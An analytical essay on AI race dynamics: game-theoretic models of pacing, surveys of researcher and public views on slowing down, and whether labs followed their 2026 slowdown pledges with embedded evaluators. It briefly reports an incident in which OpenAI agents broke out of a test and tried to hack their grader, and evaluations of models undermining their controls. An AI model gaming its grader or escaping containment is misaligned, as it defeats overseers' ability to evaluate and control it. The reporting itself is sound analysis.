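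The lower cutoff, λ = 0.05, is both the point where the firms' preference changes and the point below which either firm would break away from pacing. Below it, a firm that races forever can get at least the value of a shared race, whatever its rival does, and that is more than pacing is worth. Above it, pacing can last as long as each firm responds to a breakaway by racing too. At λ = 0.08, for example, a firm that broke away would give up pacing worth 10 and soon be in a shared race worth 7.7.

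The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival always races. When both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own progress but is hurt less by its rival's, so its growth falls by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.05. A firm that slows while its rival races loses the full (1 − g)α, or 0.10. At a hazard of 0.08, slowing down is therefore worthwhile if both firms do it, but not if only one does. The firms can agree about everything, including the danger, and still end up in a race worth 7.7 when a shared slowdown would be worth 10.

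The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β. If one firm's progress didn't hurt the other, β would be zero and the firms could not get stuck. If rivalry is weak, they can get stuck only within a narrow range of hazards. With α = 0.12 and β = 0.02, the upper cutoff is only 0.06, so at a hazard of 0.08 a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing. Its restraint would keep both firms safe until the rival caught up.

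Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which slowing alone is almost worthwhile. A firm with a small lead considers keeping to the safety threshold until its rival catches up, then racing. If the rival always races, slowing first is worth 0.3396 to the leader for each unit of its current profit, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, even though slowing would lose it only about 1.5%. If the leader expected the rival to start pacing after catching up, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety. Between the cutoffs, then, what the firms expect of each other determines the outcome.

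Firms that delay a pause too long can also lose their reason to pause. Once capability has passed the threshold, existing models stay dangerous during a pause, so the firms give up growth and still face the hazard until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.08, with the same numbers as before, two equally capable firms gain from pausing only if safety will catch up in less than about 2.3 years. Safety advances half as fast here as capability does at full speed, so each year of racing past the threshold adds a year to the pause required. After about 2.3 years of this, both firms prefer to keep racing, and the collective action problem has become a deadlock although nobody has changed their view of the danger. At a hazard of 0.20, the longest worthwhile pause rises to about 5.2 years.

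### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify this. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every lab's stake.

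When the labs race, each spends half of its computing power on this research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their combined payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the risk to about 6%. At the pace the racing labs choose, another month of delay by all three would still make survival almost 9% more likely. Under the common rule, they would accept a month's delay to make survival a quarter of one percent more likely.

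The labs race for two reasons. Each hopes to take the prize from the others, and each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the risk would fall to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab already counted all the danger it adds, the same change would close only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, it closes 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so a lab that ignores most of the danger will take more risk for the same improvement in its chance of winning.

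These figures assume that racing is extremely dangerous. Gan took the 75% risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and repeated the calculation with a 25% risk. At the lower risk, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%. The labs' failure to account for the danger they pose to one another therefore matters more on average than their contest for the prize.

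The calculation shows that labs which believed in a 75% risk would need a strong competitive motive to put half their computing power into research. It cannot show that competition is the reason real labs move fast, because Gan assumed that racing labs use this share and then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model would produce it. The labs in the model also know the risk. A real lab might put just as much into research because it thinks the risk is tiny, and applying the model to that lab would wrongly attribute its choice to competition rather than disagreement about the risk.

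Gan also found that rivals respond only weakly to one lab's restraint. If one lab nearly stopped its research, the other two would cut their research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. With a smaller prize, rivals can speed up in response to a small slowdown, so the Chicago result that commitment by one firm slows the others does not always hold.

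The number of labs has a large effect. Two labs use 11% of their computing power for research and face a 53% risk, while four use 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't change the total danger if every lab's research share stays the same. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may race less hard as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

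Labs slow down when a lead is worth less, much as a smaller prize favors a pause in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. If arriving early raised a lab's chance of winning by half as much, three labs would spend about 8% on research and face a 49% risk.

### Whether rivals should know more about each other

Whether a race is safer when competitors can see each other's progress depends on the model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams, complete enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if each knows everyone's.

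Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It gains nothing by doing so if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), its payoff from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% chance of disaster. A leader that didn't know how close its rival was would have no reason to choose exactly this level of safety.

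Full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if each also knows the other's. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows even its own capability.

The danger of full knowledge also depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) modelled a race in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning. Competitors cut safety to get ahead when they learn they are close, but feel less pressure to do so when they learn they are far apart. The more luck matters, the less a competitor gains by cutting safety. With moderate amounts of luck, public knowledge is often safer than private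 knowledge. Emery and colleagues think real races involve luck, partly because several lines of research might lead to advanced AI.

Fudenberg and Koh reached the opposite conclusion from *Racing to the Precipice*. They considered firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A firm that secretly breaks an understanding to limit the pace of development can build up a lead before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races. The longer firms can hide their capabilities, the more tempting it is to cheat.

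The delay the firms can tolerate ranges from months to years. At a hazard of 0.08, with α = 0.20 and β = 0.10, they can sustain pacing with any delay shorter than about 8 years. If rivalry is fiercer, with α = 0.50 and β = 0.40, the limit falls to about 1.4 years. At a hazard of 0.052, where pacing is barely better than racing, the limit for the original pair of firms is only about five months. A few months of secrecy would therefore matter most to firms that only just prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the labs, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

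The models conflict because they let competitors use knowledge about their rivals differently. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how strong their rivals are and then choose only once how much safety to sacrifice, so learning that a rival is close tempts them to sacrifice more. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use what they learn to check that a rival is holding back and respond if it isn't, and restraint is less risky when they know the rival has kept its word.

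Faster detection has a drawback even for firms that can respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that cannot restart development once they have stopped. If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, however, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stopped first would lose ground for too long before its rival followed.

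They then supposed that each firm suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race to disaster. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will almost certainly do so. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, and faster detection of whether a rival has stopped can initially make things worse. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped can wait for proof instead of stopping unconditionally, and if both wait, neither stops. Still faster detection restores the early stop, because a firm that stops can then count on its rival to respond quickly.

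Publishing research is different from revealing how advanced a lab is. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Each lab would also take the full danger into account, because its research would move every lab forward. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. That last problem may rule the idea out for a government that wants to preserve a national lead.

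### The limits of the models

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which greater danger deters no one, because each competitor suffers the same loss whether its own AI or a rival's causes the disaster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can reduce the danger by slowing down, so greater danger gives them more reason to do so. Whether a lab should change its behavior in response to a warning about AI therefore depends partly on whether it thinks its own restraint would make anyone safer.

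Fudenberg and Koh also assume only two firms, both of which know the hazard, and this makes pacing look easier to arrange than it probably is. A real lab has to guess what several rivals believe, and between the two cutoffs, a wrong guess is enough to keep it racing.

The firms ignore the public's losses, but having to bear them could reverse the firms' preference for racing at a hazard of 0.03. Suppose a disaster would also cost the public a fixed amount. That loss counts for a sixth of its size when discounted at 15% a year and weighted by when the disaster is likely to come. A firm that had to bear it would prefer pacing if the full loss exceeded 15 times the firm's current annual profit. For a firm earning $10 billion a year, the threshold is $150 billion, far less than a large catastrophe would cost.

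Real people may not calculate as the firms in these models do. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players' measured attitudes to risk did not significantly predict unsafe choices after controlling for their position and the history of the game. Players responded to their rivals and tended to continue as they had begun. This is some evidence that competition can lead people who are not reckless by temperament to act recklessly. But the experimenters set the level of risk, so the result is little evidence of how people behave when they disagree about how large the risk is.

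The biggest gap is the hazard itself, which nobody has the data to measure. Suppose an observer thinks hazards of 0.03 and 0.08 are equally likely, and the labs then race above the safety threshold for three years without a disaster. The chance of this is 91% at the lower hazard and 79% at the higher one, so the observer should now give the lower hazard a probability of only 54%. The two firms that wanted opposite things at the start could reasonably still disagree after those three years. Near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face might provide more evidence, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster either happens or doesn't, so near misses cannot help the firms estimate the hazard.

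## What surveys show about who wants to slow down

Nobody can measure how dangerous AI is, so decisions about the pace of development depend on what people believe about the danger. In November 2026, a survey found that more than half of the AI researchers who took part favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) took the result as a sign that unease about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

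If most researchers think this, it is hard to argue that only a fringe of experts sees a reason to slow down. But "slowing or stopping" covers everyone from people who want a few more months of testing to people who want a ban. Some might want a slowdown only if China joined.

The result could also depend on who replied. Suppose 40% of AI researchers want to slow down, and they are twice as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about it. Then 57% of the replies would favor slowing down. Choosing whom to invite can have a similar effect. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, given them memos by leading advocates of those ideas, and then polled them.

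### How far researchers have moved

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. All had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 20,000 people were invited, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly 14% took part.

Between 38% and 51% of these researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Yet they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of them still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. The researchers agreed much more broadly that research on reducing the risks deserved higher priority. A researcher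 who fears extinction may want more of that research and still think that slowing down would waste time or help a reckless competitor.

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take the next large survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) analyzes 4,260 replies, or about 4% of those invited. (The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.) According to Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it.

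The field was divided in 2023, more respondents opposed top speed than supported it in 2024, and a majority favored slowing or stopping in 2026. Some of this apparent shift could come from the wording, since the questions and respondents differed across the three surveys. Someone can oppose going "as quickly as possible" and be content with the current pace. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general, while the 2026 result concerns frontier development, which a researcher who works on medical imaging might gladly see slowed.

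Asking the same question in successive surveys would give a clearer answer. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused almost all of its questions from 2016 and 2022, so its results can be compared with theirs. Katja Grace, replying to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), wrote that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon".

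The AI Impacts surveys do show how fast opinion can change on a related question. In 2022, respondents as a group gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. It had moved by only one year in the six years before 2022. A real shift between 2023 and 2026 in views on how fast AI should develop would therefore not be surprising.

### Why the figures on worry conflict

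When O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% of researchers named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers see AI as a more normal technology than the public debate suggests. They also criticized the 2023 survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of extinction, which they said treated expertise in AI as an ability to predict the future. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich also objected to that survey's framing.

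However, asking people for their greatest worry shows how they rank the dangers, not how large they think each one is. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation as their greatest worry, because it is already happening. So the 3% and the much higher figures from 2023 could both accurately describe the same people.

Concern is higher in studies of how severe the risks are. MIT Sloan describes a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see one another's replies between rounds. The 272 experts judged the catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the level that safety standards normally tolerate. In interviews summarized by The Attack Surface, 20 of 25 AI researchers ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks.

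The size of a risk matters more than its rank for deciding whether to slow down, since a 5% chance of extinction would be a strong reason for caution even if it ranked fourth. But in the 2024 survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. The 87% would probably reject a permanent stop, but they could still accept pacing, which delays the benefits without giving them up.

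Small changes in a question can also produce very different numbers. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents when AI would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half how likely it was to do so by a given year. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The effect can be far larger for existential risk. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* cites a 2023 survey in which the wording changed the answers by a factor of 750,000. Such probabilities are poor measures of what anyone believes, although a difference between two groups that saw the same question can still be informative.

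### What the public wants

Polls of the American public have fewer problems with self-selection, at least when the pollster recruits people at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on one such poll, in which the AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Of those adults, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. Another 27% of adults thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

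An earlier poll, reported in September in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though many were hopeful about scientific advances.

Fear of AI does not keep people from using it. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) discusses why people who believe this carry on as before. One answer is that a person who gave up chatbots would lose a useful tool without slowing AI development, so continued use is weak evidence that the fear is insincere.

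The British public appears warier of AI than AI researchers are. In a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey, 28% of people in the UK thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, about three times the share among researchers, according to a comparison by O'Donovan and colleagues. The gap comes more from doubts about the benefits than from different fears. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as likely harms. The survey did not measure support for a slowdown.

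The AP-NORC poll also asked Americans what their government should prioritize. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between them. If 47% rated competition with China highly, at least 11% of adults both hold that view and think AI is moving too fast. These people are the most likely to support a slowdown only if China joined it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it" when she spoke to the Associated Press, so she would probably not set that condition.

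Voters who want a slower pace have no obvious party to choose. 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly. A large majority can therefore have little influence on policy, even in an election year.

### Why experts still disagree

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, the split would be even if one expert expected an event in 2030 and another expected it in 2040, each with a standard deviation of five years.

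The panelists disagree a lot, but they also have a lot of doubt about their own forecasts, so new evidence could change many of their minds. The even split is for all the panel's questions combined, though, and opinions about catastrophe may be harder to change.

Most of the panel's forecasts implied much slower progress than the lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey had expected it to take 27 years before AI could solve a mathematical problem of that kind. Experts who see little danger because they expect slow progress have a reason to reconsider whenever AI reaches such a milestone early.

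Others may expect rapid progress and still see little danger in it. To tell such views apart, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried out conditional questions on eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. One question was how likely AI progress would be to become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Someone who thinks AI is far from that milestone could change their mind when a model reaches it, but someone who thinks the milestone would make little difference would need evidence about what happens afterwards.

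Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, people who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI thought AI was so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe that didn't involve it, while people who attributed less to AI thought the other dangers were substantial on their own. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, one forecaster might count the deaths under AI and another under biology, even if they agreed on how likely the attack was.

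Experts also disagree about how many countries and companies a slowdown would have to include. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Of these, 46% expected only a few actors, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. CFR traces the split to whether people think progress will keep requiring ever more computing power. If it does, a deal among a few labs and governments could hold for years. If methods that need less computing power take over, the same deal would soon leave out many of those able to build dangerous systems. People who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether a slowdown is worth negotiating.

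### The people who decide

Very few of the people in these surveys can slow AI down, and a majority among researchers does not show that the heads of AI labs agree. If 55% of researchers favored slowing and five lab heads were drawn at random from the profession, the chance that all five favored it would be only 5%. A single refusal may be enough to keep the others from slowing. Real lab heads are not a random sample, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

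With support from the Future of Life Institute, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners and policymakers, from former under secretaries in the US government to retired generals and admirals. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the institute reported that 61% put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. Mariami Tkeshelashvili reported in the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years.

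Asking people to compare the risk with the value of staying ahead is more useful than asking about worry alone, because it shows whether they think the danger is worth accepting. But the comparison doesn't specify what China would do, so an official who finds the risk intolerable might still keep racing, believing that China would create the same risk if America stopped. The sample is also small, and many respondents have left government.

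Serving officials have hedged less. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the view from the Treasury: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". This reasoning is consistent with a collective action problem, but a government that would refuse to pause under any circumstances could also give it, because it only explains what the United States will do if China races.

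Low expectations of other governments may also discourage anyone from proposing a deal. More than 80% of CFR's experts expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with the technology. But people can expect fragmentation and still want an agreement, so this pessimism is not evidence that they would reject one.

### Questions that would separate the explanations

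Few surveys ask people whether they would slow down if others did. Two proposals from 2026 would partly fill this gap. One, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and the best ways to address them. It predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority, but perhaps some unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries. Existing surveys contain little information about Chinese opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues offered their survey only in English, and 8% of the respondents who named a country worked in China.

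*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes asking lab researchers when they would act on their concern, then inviting them to pledge to walk out together once a set condition was met. Its provisional list of labs includes Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the American companies. A pledge would reveal more than a survey answer because those who signed it might have to give up their jobs.

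Asking the people who run a lab the following questions would do more to tell the two explanations apart. With small changes, the same questions would also work for governments.

| Question | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| If every other frontier lab, including those in China, verifiably halved the speed of its capability gains for a year, should yours do the same? | "No" points to disagreement. "Yes" means the lab would at least join a slowdown. |
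| Should your lab do this if no other lab does? | "No" from someone who would join the others points to a collective action problem. |
| If all the others had slowed, and nobody could detect secret training at your lab, should it still keep to the limit? | "No" suggests a prisoner's dilemma, and "yes" a stag hunt. |
| How likely is a catastrophe in the next five years if every lab keeps its present speed? How likely is it if every lab halves it? | The two figures separate doubts about the danger from doubts about the use of delay. |
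| How many of the other labs' leaders would agree to a joint slowdown? | Comparing the guesses with the real answers would show whether the labs misjudge one another. |

Suppose three leaders all refuse a joint slowdown to half speed. The first puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% at either speed, so sees nothing to fix. The second puts it at 10% at the current speed and 9% at half speed, so doubts that slowing down would help much. The third puts it at 10% at the current speed and 2% at half speed, so accepts both the danger and the remedy. This leader must be giving more weight to earlier benefits or less to the people who would bear the loss. Better evidence of danger might persuade the first leader, but would do little to change the minds of the other two.

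For lab employees, who are far more numerous, an experiment would work better than a direct question about motives. A pollster could tell half of them, chosen at random, to assume that rivals keep racing, and the other half that rivals have verifiably slowed. Each would then say whether their own lab should slow down. If 30% said yes when rivals raced and 70% when rivals slowed, competition would be what holds back 40% of the staff. The remaining 30% would refuse in either case. (This assumes that nobody wants to slow down only when rivals don't.)

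Leaders have more reason than employees to misstate their views, because a public "yes" is good publicity and a public "no" could be a bargaining position. An independent pollster could question them in confidence and publish only how many would join a slowdown. If five out of six said yes, those five would learn that most of their rivals were willing, and the sixth could remain anonymous.

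## Whether the labs act as they say

Until someone runs such a poll, the best evidence of what lab leaders want is how their companies behave. Autumn 2026 was an unusually good test because the heads of four competing labs all said publicly, on one Saturday in September, that AI should advance more slowly, and each had chances to act on it over the next twelve weeks.

### Nine hours in September

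Berkowitz lists the replies to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time on September 12. An hour later Elon Musk, whose AI company was missing from the employees' statement in July, shared the essay and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

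They endorsed slowing down without saying how fast AI development should go. Altman came closest to specifying a speed. According to the Associated Press, he wrote that AI progress would stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring are worth their significant costs.

Amodei gave two reasons for the call. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. Other labs, including Anthropic, had seen similar but milder incidents, and Amodei thought every lab should act as if its own agents had carried out the attack.

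He also thought that extra time had become useful, which he had not thought in 2023. A lab that changes its mind about this can start to want a joint slowdown even if its estimate of the danger has not risen.

Competition had not eased. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Meta was catching up. If the pressure to race was as strong in September as in January, something else prompted the leaders to speak, and the obvious explanation is that their beliefs had changed.

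But circumstances had changed as well as beliefs. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning, elections were 51 days away, and legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. A chief executive could have posted the same message for that reason, without any change in belief. Agreeing also became easier as the day went on, since by evening a leader who kept quiet risked looking reckless by comparison.

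Three of the four had expressed similar views before September. Amodei and Hassabis had said at Davos that they would prefer a slower pace. After the July attack, Altman said on a podcast that labs might have to pace development to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios.

The evidence supports Amodei's first reason. METR, which had staff inside Anthropic that autumn, found that progress there had sped up and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). But METR dated the start of the acceleration to about October 2025 and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed at first. Anthropic had therefore been accelerating for most of a year before Amodei asked the industry to slow down.

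A change of belief probably explains part of what the leaders said. If doubt about the danger had been the main reason their labs moved fast, the labs should have slowed after that change.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI had already paused its training once, after the July attack. The attack reached a second company, Modal Labs, and Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios.

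The pause is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to slow the industry. A company whose agents have just broken out of a test has its own reasons to stop and find the fault, and even Jensen Huang, who opposes any slowdown, recommends doing so. Outsiders also don't know how long the pause lasted, so they can't tell how much OpenAI gave up by pausing.

The second sacrifice was financial. In an interview that Fortune released on the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Putting off a record-breaking share sale is harder to fake than an endorsement on social media, but it doesn't require OpenAI to postpone any training run. The delay mostly makes a later slowdown easier, since OpenAI won't have new public shareholders who expect rapid growth.

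Anthropic chose the other order. It went public in mid-November and announced a training delay less than two weeks later.

### Whether progress slowed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rates models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch gave Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On November 17, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

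The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is a little over four months of progress at that rate. Epoch found that the new record was ahead of the earlier trend, so on this measure AI progress was not slowing down.

However, Fable 5.2 came out only 58 days after Amodei's essay. Labs take months to train and test a frontier model, so Anthropic had probably done much of the work before September 12. The November releases show that neither lab held back a finished product, but they show much less about what the labs have decided to train since. The first models developed entirely after the declarations will probably not appear until 2027.

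METR's estimate is also mostly backward-looking, because it compares Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with the year and a half before. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was only 1.4. METR thought Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

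Taken at face value, this evidence shows that Anthropic, the lab calling most loudly for a slower pace, had been speeding up more than the field. That is awkward for Anthropic, but it doesn't prove bad faith, because a lab that expects everyone to accept a limit soon has a reason to be ahead when the limit takes effect.

Altman's definition of pacing makes the promise hard to check from outside. Suppose help from AI would raise the index's growth from 14 points a year to 28, but the labs hold it to 21. They would have paced themselves in Altman's sense, yet outsiders would see AI improving faster than ever. Nobody can tell whether the labs held back without knowing how fast they could have gone, so the promise means little without inspectors.

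### Outsiders in the building

Under Amodei's plan, each lab would give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, including desks, badges and company laptops. The evaluators could then check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only its developer is using it, and how much damage it does depends partly on how well the developer monitors it. Nobody can learn how good that monitoring is by testing the model alone.

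METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, run before the September declarations, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models. Meta later refused to join a coordinated slowdown, so a lab's willingness to admit inspectors does not show that it wants to slow down.

Anthropic moved first in the autumn, announcing on October 15 that METR had begun work under the new terms and that the company was also using SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.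 Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive details.

It used that power to make heavy cuts to METR's November report about the speed of its research, and told METR that the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that was the reason, competition limits how much a lab can prove about itself, because the details that would convince a rival might also help it catch up.

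The arrangement still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

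Anthropic had set a threshold meant to give early warning of dangerous acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

In September, before any of this came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR shares a research center with staff from AI labs, and some of its people have close social ties to lab employees. Gyges also thought that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR's willingness to correct Anthropic in public partly answers the worry about independence, but the objections about staffing and authority stand. The work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people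 over eleven weeks, and METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal power to demand records.

METR also had nothing to enforce. It could estimate how fast Anthropic was going, but Anthropic had not promised to stay below any particular speed.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman had called the idea great and promised evaluators "employee level" access, but Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo would send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

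NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad it was happening at all and thought the four groups were good choices. But he noticed that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's September 12 pledge, which he took as a retreat to the weaker of the two commitments.

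According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo was saying by December 4 that OpenAI had narrowed the work further. Apollo said it might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect this. Apollo could complain in public because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Its complaint caused OpenAI some embarrassment within three weeks, which suggests that the right is worth having even when the access is poor.

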